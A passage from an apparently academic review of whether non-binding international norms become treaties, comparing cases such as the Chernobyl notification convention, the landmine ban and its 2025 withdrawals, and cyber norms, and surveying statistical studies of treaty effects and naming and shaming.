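Accounts of the decision to sign the Final Act also conflict on whether the KGB foresaw the danger. Loth describes a heated Politburo debate in July 1975 in which Andropov, the head of the KGB, was among those who feared Western interference, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that "we are masters in our own house". This scene comes from the memoir of the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Bencsik, following the historian Marie-Pierre Rey, writes that Andropov helped win over a hesitant leadership on the grounds that the concessions would exist only on paper. Andropov may have said both things at different times.

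Historians' conclusions also depend on which records survive and which they are allowed to read. *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* left out a full study of the Vienna meeting because the relevant state papers were still closed in 2012. *Defining the Ideological ‘Enemy’*, a study of KGB reports, relies on copies that the KGB's partner services kept in Berlin and Warsaw. Human rights groups kept thorough records of their campaigns, but many East Europeans who simply lost faith in the system left none, so historians who work mainly from the campaigners' papers are likely to find that campaigning mattered.

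Even complete archives could not show what leaders would have done if the Helsinki negotiations had failed. Comparing countries that signed an agreement with countries that did not can sometimes help, but every communist government in the Soviet bloc signed, and Albania, which did not, was too unusual to serve as a control. The problem is smaller for a single decision, such as the Polish amnesty, where the people involved discussed their reasons at the time.

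The risk of distortion in later accounts is probably greatest for Gorbachev's own motives. Advisers and opponents began publishing their memoirs before the Soviet Union collapsed, and Kalinovsky notes that Gorbachev continued to shape how people remembered those years. Someone who had used the Final Act in 1988 because it was a convenient argument had good reason to remember later that he had believed in it.

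## Non-binding norms in other fields: which became treaties and which did not

Historians can learn a lot about a single agreement from its archives, but to learn how often soft law hardens, they have to compare several agreements, including some that never became law. Of the eight in the table, six led to binding rules and two have not. These cases were not chosen at random, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how often soft law hardens in general.

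| First text | Binding text | Years between | Trigger | Main sponsors | Did it bind the states that mattered most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | Two human rights covenants, 1966 | 18 | No single event, though many former colonies joined the UN around 1960 | UN Commission on Human Rights, later African and Asian states | Partly: the Soviet Union joined both, the United States and China one each |
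| UN declaration on outer space, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 3 | Approaching Moon landings | United States and Soviet Union | Yes |
| OECD privacy guidelines, 1980 | EU data protection regulation (GDPR), 2016 | 36 | Growth of online services and differences between national laws | European Commission and Parliament | EU members yes, the United States no |
| IAEA guidelines on nuclear accidents, 1984 and 1985 | Two conventions, 1986 | Under 3 | Chernobyl | Netherlands, Sweden and United States at first, then the IAEA's board | Yes, except for accidents with nuclear weapons |
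| Forest principles, 1992 | None | 34 so far | None | G7, later Canada | No |
| Ottawa Declaration on landmines, 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 1 | Older talks ended without a ban | Canada, other small and middle powers, campaign groups | No |
| UN principles on business and human rights, 2011 | EU due diligence directive, 2024 | 13 | Collapse of a Bangladeshi factory building, 2013 | France, European Parliament, campaign groups | Only large companies active in the EU |
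| UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace, 2015 | None | 11 so far | Several major attacks, without result | Russia and China favour a treaty, the United States and its allies do not | No |

### Nuclear accidents: a draft waiting for a disaster

Ships and aircraft have long been subject to binding international rules, but a nuclear power station stays in one country, and governments for many years treated its safety as a domestic matter. In the 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance but concluded that it was unattainable. In 1967 the agency instead circulated model texts for smaller agreements.

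The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that governments draft a convention on nuclear safety and mutual assistance. Others thought this would take too long. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes the compromise, in which the IAEA would first write advisory norms that negotiators could perhaps use later for a binding text. The IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and guidelines on warning other countries a year later.

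The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), is eight pages long. It advises neighbouring states that they "may wish to consider" making arrangements to warn each other of a radioactive release. Nineteen countries, including the Soviet Union, sent experts or observers to the meetings that produced it.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials told other governments nothing until 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The guidelines had evidently not changed Soviet conduct, although they were only advice on agreements that neighbouring states might make.

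The treaties then came quickly. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two draft agreements that took both sets of guidelines into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and finished on 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on early notification entered into force a month later, since it needed the consent of only three states, and the convention on assistance followed in February 1987.

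Much of the notification convention's content came from the guidelines. They list what a neighbour would need to know in an emergency, including the plant involved, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather and the protective measures taken. Article 5 of the convention makes almost the same list compulsory, with a few additions such as the cause. The convention also extends the duty to any country that the release might affect, however far away. Sweden's expert said that there had been no binding multilateral obligations of this type before.

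The convention also kept a weakness in the guidelines' wording. Both cover releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" abroad. At the closing session, recorded in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Swiss expert warned that countries would interpret the phrase very differently, as European governments had just done with radiation limits after Chernobyl. Italy's expert objected that the country where the accident happened would judge whether it met the test. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to a probable source in the southern Urals. Russia, a party to the convention, denied that there had been an accident. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were low, so it was hard to prove that Russia had broken a rule.

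The longest argument in Vienna was over whether the duty to report accidents should cover nuclear weapons and tests. Many delegations wanted it to, but Iran's expert said two countries had opposed this. Under the compromise, states "may" report such accidents. China, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would do so voluntarily. The treaty was binding, but its provision on weapons and tests, where the nuclear powers most wanted to keep their freedom, therefore stayed soft law.

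With that exception, the important states are bound. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and four international organisations.

Three governments had wanted a treaty before the guidelines existed, and Chernobyl would probably have led to one without them. The guidelines more plausibly explain why the treaty was adopted so quickly. After the same accident, governments took until 1994 to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants. The 1986 negotiators may have moved faster partly because they had a usable draft, but it is also much easier to promise a warning than to accept international obligations about how to run a reactor.

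Non-binding norms can become treaties without a disaster. The IAEA issued recommendations in 1972 on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* recounts that a review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took up the idea of a convention in 1975, and governments adopted one in 1979. It took more than seven years to enter into force. The IAEA's 2004 code of conduct on radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and factories, is still non-binding. These texts came from the same organisation, and most of them concern the same technology, so the organisation alone can't explain why some became binding and others didn't.

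### Landmines: a treaty without the largest military powers

When the campaign to ban landmines began, a binding 1980 protocol already restricted how armies could use them. Governments revised it in May 1996, but the talks ran by consensus, so any country could block a ban, and the revised protocol fell far short of one.

Canada then invited governments that favoured a landmine ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, where fifty of them signed a non-binding declaration promising to work for one. At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted the text, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, lobbied governments throughout.

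The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before the main duties applied and a way to withdraw when under attack. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

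Russia and China also stayed out. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them. In the two cases Petrova studied, the landmine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, private groups and a few leading governments deliberately set off a cascade. Governments joined early because they aspired to leadership and campaigners praised them for it. Finnemore and Sikkink had instead emphasised pressure on laggards and the imitation of peers.

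If Petrova is right, great-power opposition can help smaller states, since Canada or Norway has little room to take the initiative on a subject that the United States is already leading. Petrova's argument also implies that a cascade can start earlier than the older theory expects. The fifty governments at Ottawa were about a quarter of the world's states, somewhat below the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms begin to tip. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has borrowed heavily from the Ottawa precedent.

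The argument explains how a treaty can attract many members, but not how it becomes effective. Most of the governments that sought leadership had little need for mines, but some signatories, including Britain, France and Italy, had produced them in large numbers. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so for many of them joining clearly involved more than signing.

The United States also changed its conduct for a long time without joining the treaty. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002 and, until 2024, transferred none of the banned types abroad. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. Some of this restraint may have come from the treaty and the stigma it created. But President Bill Clinton had supported a ban before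 the treaty existed, and American forces fought few wars during those years where such mines would have helped them much.

### Forests: thirty-four years of further talks

The forest principles came out of a failed attempt to write a treaty. In July 1990 G7 leaders called for a global forest convention, which they hoped to finish by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Developing countries with large forests, above all Malaysia and India, refused. They regarded forests as a national resource and suspected that rich countries, which had cleared many of their own forests and burned most of the fossil fuel, wanted others to bear the cost of absorbing the carbon.

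At Rio the two sides settled for a text whose full title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". It affirms each state's sovereign right to use its forests and calls for states to manage them sustainably. Governments agreed to keep assessing the principles.

They kept this promise. A temporary UN panel discussed forests from 1995 to 1997, a second did so until 2000, and the permanent UN Forum on Forests then took over. Meanwhile, Canada became the leading advocate of a treaty, Malaysia came to support one, and the United States turned against the idea. In 2007, fifteen years after the promise, the forum produced another non-binding text.

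In 2011, European ministers opened separate negotiations on a binding agreement among fewer countries with more similar interests. The talks ended in 2013 without an agreement.

At the Rio summit, governments opened binding conventions on climate change and biological diversity for signature, but they did not agree on a forest treaty. The public mood and many of the delegations were the same for all three issues. The main difference was what each treaty would ask of countries and offer them in return. The climate convention asked little of developing countries, and the biodiversity convention recognised their rights over genetic resources and promised them a share of the benefits. A forest treaty would have placed the main burden on countries with forests, and nobody offered them enough money to accept it.

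Some of the substance of the Rio text later became law in major importing markets. The United States banned imports of illegally logged timber in 2008, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 2010. In 2023 the EU passed a regulation banning imports of goods such as beef, soy and palm oil produced on recently deforested land, but it has twice postponed applying it. These laws use access to rich markets to influence how other countries treat their forests, which is close to what Malaysia and India had objected to in 1992. They resulted more from campaigns against illegal logging and deforestation than from the Rio text.

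The forest principles closely fit Floridi's description of substitutive soft law. Each new panel or forum let governments keep talking without deciding on a treaty. It is less clear that the talks prevented one, because the disagreement over costs came first and the main opponents would probably have refused a treaty in 1995 or 2005 even without a forum. The forest principles also had a review clause and led to no treaty, which suggests that such a clause is weak evidence that a treaty will follow.

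### Cyberspace: agreed norms and repeated attacks

In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. States should not, for example, deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding.

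On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. On the same day, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. The US Justice Department later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack, and Russia has denied involvement. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military as well.

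Governments wrote two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident, but none after the NotPetya cyberattack. The Soviet Union had no interest in causing another nuclear accident and lost little by promising to report one. States conduct cyber operations on purpose, usually in secret, and several of the most active states would have to agree to any treaty. Proving who is responsible is also slow and may require a government to reveal its own methods.

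The big powers also disagree about what a treaty should contain. Russia and China have advocated new binding rules for years, and their proposals cover information that crosses borders as well as attacks on computers. Western governments fear that such a treaty would legitimise censorship. They argue that existing international law already applies, and prefer to work out how it does. In 2018 the General Assembly created two groups on the same subject, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States, much as Shaffer and Pollack's theory predicts. But in 2021 both groups endorsed the same eleven norms, so the rivalry did not undo what governments had already agreed.

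The norms have gained tighter procedures instead. Governments have named emergency contacts, and in July 2025 UN members agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum. Southeast Asian governments subscribed to the norms in 2018. Western governments cite them when they accuse another state of an attack, and the EU has sanctioned Russian, Chinese and North Korean targets under its own rules. Critics can therefore use the text much as monitors used the Helsinki Final Act, but against governments that seem to care less about the criticism and have had little to lose.

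The neighbouring subject of cybercrime did harden into a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, on an initiative that began with Russia, and many states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It covers criminals, electronic evidence and cooperation between police forces. Even governments that distrust each other usually find it easier to agree on punishing private offenders than on restricting their own intelligence services.

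The cyber norms are eleven years old, which is too young to count as a failure. But the uncertainty that Abbott and Snidal emphasise does not easily explain why the norms have not progressed toward a treaty, since governments have learned a great deal about cyberattacks since 2015.

### Human rights, space, privacy and supply chains

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most cited precedent, and its drafters intended from the beginning that a treaty would follow. In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights planned an international bill of rights in three parts: a declaration, a covenant and measures to implement them. On 10 December 1948, the day it adopted the Declaration, the General Assembly also asked the commission, in a separate resolution, to give priority to the covenant. The Declaration contains none of Floridi's four indicators, but that resolution contains the most important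 one, a statement that a binding text should follow.

Even so, the covenants took eighteen years to adopt and another ten to enter into force. The Cold War caused much of the delay, and so did a dispute over whether social and economic rights belonged in the same treaty as civil and political ones. The dispute ended with two treaties. Newly independent states in Africa and Asia helped complete them in the 1960s. The Soviet Union ratified both covenants in 1973. The United States ratified only the one on civil and political rights, in 1992 and with many reservations. China ratified only the one on economic and social rights, in 2001.

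The norms for outer space became a treaty in just over three years. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles in December 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty, which repeats most of them, opened for signature in January 1967. Both bar countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as their territory. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could send people into space, and both expected to be able to reach the Moon soon. Neither knew which would arrive first, so each had reason to prefer a rule that protected the loser. Like the CSCE's notices of military exercises, the treaty gave each side something valuable from its rival.

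Space law also includes a failure, the 1979 Moon Agreement, which declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and required an international system to govern their use. The United States, Russia and China, the only countries to have launched people into space themselves, have not joined it. By 1979 the rule would have limited possible future profits, and the countries most likely to earn them had little to gain from sharing.

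On privacy, national law shaped soft law as much as soft law shaped later legislation. In 1980 the OECD adopted guidelines on how organisations should handle personal data, with principles such as collecting only what is necessary for a stated purpose. Several of these principles reappear in the EU's GDPR, which passed in 2016 and has applied since 2018. But the German state of Hesse already had a data protection law in 1970 and Sweden had one in 1973, and the OECD guidelines were partly an attempt to stop such laws from diverging and obstructing trade. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on the subject in January 1981, four months after the guidelines.

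The United States helped write the OECD guidelines but still had no general federal privacy law 45 years later. American companies must still follow the GDPR when they serve people in the EU, and some apply parts of it elsewhere for convenience. A binding rule in one large market can thus affect companies whose own government has refused to adopt it.

In 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to give legal standing to draft norms that would have placed duties directly on companies. John Ruggie, a political scientist who took over the subject for the UN, avoided another fight about binding rules and wrote principles on business and human rights that companies could accept. They ask a company to investigate whether its operations and suppliers harm people, and to deal with any harm it finds. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011.

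In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers who made clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and legislators used the disaster to argue for a binding duty, which France enacted in 2017. Germany passed a similar law in 2021, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive on due diligence for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. At the UN, governments have been negotiating a treaty on the subject since 2014 and have not finished.

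Soft law probably contributed a good deal here. The directive uses the principles' central idea and much of their vocabulary. Large companies had also been practising some form of due diligence for years, and a few supported legislation because they wanted competitors to bear the same costs.

### Hardened norms that softened again

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that the ministers said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland's government announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five countries gave formal notice between late June and August.

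Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. Abramson says no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) describes as unprecedented.

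Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing country is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied at their December meeting that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule against wartime withdrawal is sensible, since a weapons ban is of little use if armies can abandon it when a war starts, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave beforehand.

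Russia's neighbours could tolerate its absence from the treaty as long as they did not expect to fight it. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the neighbours concluded that they could no longer safely give up a weapon that their likely enemy had kept. Great-power opposition may help a norm spread quickly among smaller states, as Petrova argues, but it leaves the norm vulnerable where those states border a great power that rejected it.

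So far the treaty has not collapsed. It had 166 members on 1 December 2025 (Landmine Monitor, 2025), so the five exits leave it with about 160. The five also joined fairly late, and in the threshold model latecomers do the least damage by leaving. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). Canada, Norway and the other early leaders have stayed. The five governments clearly coordinated, but they also faced the same threat at the same time, so their leaving together is weak evidence that any of them left because the others did.

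Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals from the ban can explain little of this total, since none took effect before the last week of the year. Most of the harm comes from wars in which at least one side never accepted the ban or ignores it.

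American policy, which rested on no treaty, changed much more easily. The Biden administration restricted the use of anti-personnel mines in 2022 and made an exception for Ukraine in late 2024. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy in a single memorandum, and a new policy was to follow that would let American forces use mines anywhere. The Baltic governments had needed votes in parliament, formal notices and a six-month wait in which other governments could object, so the treaty made their reversal slower and more visible but did not stop it.

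The EU weakened its due diligence directive before it applied to any company. In February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. Companies had complained about the cost, several member governments wanted less regulation, and the United States objected to the directive's effect on American firms. In December 2025 the EU's legislators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, remove an EU-wide rule on civil liability, and delay application until July 2029.

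The EU narrowed the duty but kept it for the largest companies. The change also shows a risk in domestic hardening, since the EU can rewrite its own directive whenever its majority changes, while Canada cannot rewrite the Mine Ban Treaty alone. The UN principles have not changed since 2011, and following them is voluntary again for companies below the new threshold.

### What eight cases can and cannot establish

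In these cases, soft law hardened when the states that mattered most wanted roughly the same rule, or at least lost little by accepting it, as with outer space and warnings of nuclear accidents. It also hardened when a group of willing states went ahead without the rest, as with landmines, or when the EU legislated for its own market. Neither happened with forests or cyberspace, where the countries whose consent was essential disagreed about the costs or the content, and a treaty among the others would not have covered most tropical forests or the most active hackers.

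Other explanations fit the cases less well. Shocks helped harden norms on nuclear accidents and supply chains, but large cyberattacks produced no treaty on state conduct, and the space treaty came without a disaster. Every norm that hardened had a committed sponsor, so a sponsor may be necessary. But it is clearly not enough, since Canada campaigned for a forest treaty for years and Russia has wanted a cyber treaty for even longer.

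This pattern is plausible, but eight cases cannot confirm it. If hardening depends on five conditions, each present or absent (a shock, a strong sponsor, agreement among the main powers, a ready draft and low costs), they can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Many other explanations would fit just as well, and anyone who already knows the outcomes can always find a condition that separates the successes from the failures. Agreement among the main powers is especially easy to see in hindsight, because a signed treaty is itself the best evidence of it.

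The choice of cases is a bigger problem. If ten of 100 declarations became law, and writers discuss eight of those ten but only two of the ninety failures, readers will see hardening in eight cases out of ten, when the real rate is one in ten. Failures are also harder to find. People remember the forest principles because the attempt at a treaty was so public, while hundreds of other declarations disappeared without an argument. Adding two failures to a list of six successes helps show how failures and successes differ, but the list still doesn't show how often declarations become law.

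The comparison also depends on when it is made. A researcher examining the Universal Declaration in 1959, when it was as old as the cyber norms are now, would have found two unfinished draft covenants and might have called it a failure. The OECD guidelines would have looked much the same in 1991 to anyone waiting for EU legislation. The forest principles are a stronger negative case because they have gone 34 years without becoming binding, longer than all but one of the successful norms in the table took. Conversely, a researcher who stopped in 2024 would have overestimated how secure the landmine treaty and the due diligence directive were.

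The cases are also not independent of each other. The EU, which is unusual in being able to pass laws for 27 countries, produced two of the binding texts. The landmine campaign became a model for the one against cluster munitions, so counting both as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence. Failures influenced later choices too, as when Ruggie chose voluntary principles because an attempt at binding norms had just collapsed.

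Even a perfect count would not show whether the soft texts caused the treaties. The sponsors of the Universal Declaration and of the nuclear guidelines wanted treaties before the soft texts existed, and then pushed for both. The soft texts may therefore have been an early sign of these governments' determination rather than a separate cause of success. Drafting provides better evidence, since the match between the 1985 guidelines and Article 5 strongly suggests that the guidelines influenced the convention's content. But it does not show whether governments would have adopted a convention without them.

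To estimate how often soft law hardens, a researcher would have to list a set of texts, such as every declaration the General Assembly adopted in a given decade, before looking at what became of them. The researcher would then have to follow each text for the same number of years. Most of the texts would probably be little known.

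## Statistical studies and experiments on commitments, shaming and tipping points

Statistical studies can compare more than a hundred countries over several decades. Most of them concern treaties, because a treaty has a record of which states joined and when, while the UN General Assembly often adopts declarations without a vote, which leaves no group of non-members to compare. These studies can therefore test whether governments behave better once a norm binds them. If they don't, a declaration's lack of legal force is a smaller weakness than its critics think, and its defenders have less to gain from turning it into law.

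Experiments can test soft commitments more directly, but they use survey respondents or paid volunteers in place of governments.

### Why members differ from non-members

Governments choose which treaties to join, so members usually differ from non-members before a treaty has had any effect. Suppose 50 countries practise torture and 50 do not. If 40 of the countries without torture ratify a ban but only 10 of the others do, 80 percent of the members will be free of torture, compared with 20 percent of the non-members, even if the treaty changed nothing. This bias can also make a harmless treaty look harmful, if abusive governments ratify it to deflect criticism.

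Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found, using data on 133 countries, that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the Fund encouraged countries to accept only when they looked able to comply, so the governments that accepted were mostly ones that would have complied anyway. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had looked alike before some of them accepted, and still found that acceptance had an effect.

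Researchers can control for wealth, war and other visible differences, or compare a country with its own past. They can also look for an "instrument", something that makes a country more likely to ratify but has no other connection with its conduct. A government's private intentions are the hardest difference to remove, because they affect both whether it ratifies and how it behaves afterwards, and nobody can measure them.

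### Human rights treaties and repression

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the representation of women in politics. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. Hathaway then controlled for a country's earlier record and for democracy, wealth and peace, which were also expected to improve ratings. For most of the worldwide treaties, there was no significant relationship between ratification and conduct, and where there was one, countries that had ratified did worse than expected.

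Hathaway's findings that treaty members did worse depended on whether she controlled for fixed differences between countries. Members of the Genocide Convention did significantly worse only with that control, and members of the torture convention only without it. Full democracies that had ratified did better than expected on genocide and on women in parliament, though worse on torture.

Hathaway suggests that ratification can relieve pressure on a government. The government gets credit for its stated position and, because monitoring is weak, can avoid the harder step of changing its conduct. But researchers who later looked for rewards for ratifying found very little evidence of them. Hathaway also could not find a usable instrumental variable, and does not rule out a "perverse selection effect", in which governments with worse records were more likely to ratify.

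In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied repression in 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state every year on a five-point scale, mainly from the US State Department's human rights reports, and counted how many of six main UN human rights treaties it had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations had members there. Among states with similar wealth, population, trade, democracy and past records, repression was worse where governments had ratified more treaties and milder where more of these organisations had members.

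The table gives their estimates of the chance that an otherwise average state practises "widespread" repression, the middle of their scale.

| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no ties to international organisations | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong ties | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no ties | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong ties | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratify treaties for show, and the treaties' enforcement is too weak to make them comply, but campaigners can later use the promise to put pressure on them. They note that Thomas had made a similar argument about the Helsinki Final Act.

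Their evidence that treaties do harm is weak. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect fell by half and lost statistical significance. To check for selection, they related each year's repression to the treaties a state had ratified at least a year earlier. This rules out later repression causing earlier ratification, but a government that expects to need more repression can still ratify first.

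The estimated benefit from campaigners was more robust. But the membership count isn't limited to human rights groups, and people can join foreign organisations more easily where the police leave them alone. Mild repression may therefore at least partly explain the memberships.

Simmons dealt with selection more directly in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Some governments ratify a treaty because they mean to comply. Others share its values but do not ratify because their legislature or legal system makes it difficult, and some ratify insincerely, often because their neighbours have done so. Simmons used incidental influences on ratification as instrumental variables, including a country's legal tradition and how many other countries in its region had ratified.

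Simmons found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies have less to gain from such treaties, and people in stable dictatorships run too great a risk if they invoke them. In the countries between, people have a reason to organise or sue and some chance of success. These countries tended to torture less after ratifying the torture convention, and independent courts seemed to help. The instrumental variables are open to question, however, because conduct may be improving for other reasons in regions where most governments ratify.

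Whether this supports soft law depends on how the treaties worked. Campaigners can organise around a declaration as well as a treaty, and Charter 77 used both. But a judge can usually enforce only a text with legal force, so hardening adds more if the treaties worked mainly through lawsuits than if they worked mainly through public campaigns. Simmons thinks both mattered, and their effects are hard to separate using national statistics.

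### Monitors who became stricter

Much of this research relies on ratings that scholars draw from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department. These ratings showed no improvement in human rights practices over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the monitors had changed. According to the summary that Moore quotes in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, they look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. A government that stopped making its opponents disappear but still beat prisoners could therefore get the same score in 2000 as in 1980.

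Stricter scoring can make a treaty look harmful. Suppose a government's conduct improves by one point on a five-point scale over twenty years, while monitors become one and a half points stricter. Its recorded score falls by half a point. If it ratified several treaties during those years, a researcher will find that its score fell as it ratified more treaties.

This may be why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated less harm when they allowed for differences between years, an adjustment that removes any change in strictness that affects all countries equally. That version of their model also left out past repression, so the two estimates are not exactly comparable.

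Fariss estimates how much the standard moved by comparing the annual reports with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers can revise as evidence emerges. A follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, adjusts for the moving standard and finds that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect those rights more, reversing the earlier result. This is still a correlation, and governments that were already improving may have been more likely to ratify.

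David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute the method. They replaced the ratings for torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend, which suggests that a decline in mass killing produced it. In a line-by-line reply, Fariss maintains that they provided little evidence that the standard had stayed the same. Their objection seems logically serious to me, since mass killing can decline while torture continues, but it does not show that a given score meant the same thing in 1980 as in 2000. The older evidence that treaties make conduct worse is now hard to rely on, and the newer evidence that they improve it depends on a contested model.

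### Treaties in other fields

A 2022 synthesis examined the same question for treaties on the environment, security, trade and other subjects. Its lead researcher, Steven Hoffman, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on it, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended.

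In the other fields, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the idea that reporting duties and review meetings alone can give a text much force. But "oversight" can range from serious inspections to unread reports, so an average may hide cases where it worked.

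Treaties that came out of larger negotiations also tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to get everyone's consent. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

Studies found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, soft law could influence governments too, since they also negotiate and sign declarations. However, governments may sign a treaty when they are already changing course, which would produce the same pattern.

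Pooling studies does not remove biases they share, such as selection bias. The team also had to combine outcomes as different as child labour and environmental damage, so it converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. Because a tiny effect in a very large data set can have a high Z-statistic, the synthesis is better evidence about whether treaties had detectable effects than about how large those effects were.

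### Shaming governments

Critics of a government that breaks a soft commitment usually cannot take it to court, so they publicise the breach. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied what happened in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 after UN bodies, campaign groups or the news media publicly criticised their governments. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, for instance by holding elections, but killing and torture frequently continued and sometimes increased.

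Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to change an election law but unable to control its police. Or it may use violence to offset a reform, as when a leader who has to permit an election attacks the opposition before the vote. In the second case, a critic who counts only the reform will overestimate what the publicity achieved.

Selection also biases studies of shaming, because critics tend to target governments whose abuses are severe or getting worse. Many of these governments would have continued the abuses anyway, so shaming can look ineffective or even harmful when it helps. Controlling for past abuse removes some of this bias, but not the part that arises when critics anticipate a new crackdown.

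UC San Diego reports a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for UN climate conferences. About 77 percent supported naming and shaming through public comparisons of countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected it to have a substantial effect. The respondents know the negotiations well, but their expectations are weaker evidence that shaming works than a change in emissions would be.

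### Whether voters care about a broken pledge

Survey experiments remove the selection problem because researchers decide at random who reads about a commitment, so the groups differ only by chance. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, ran one on the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement is a treaty, but its targets for cutting emissions are close to soft law because each country sets its own and faces no penalty for missing it.

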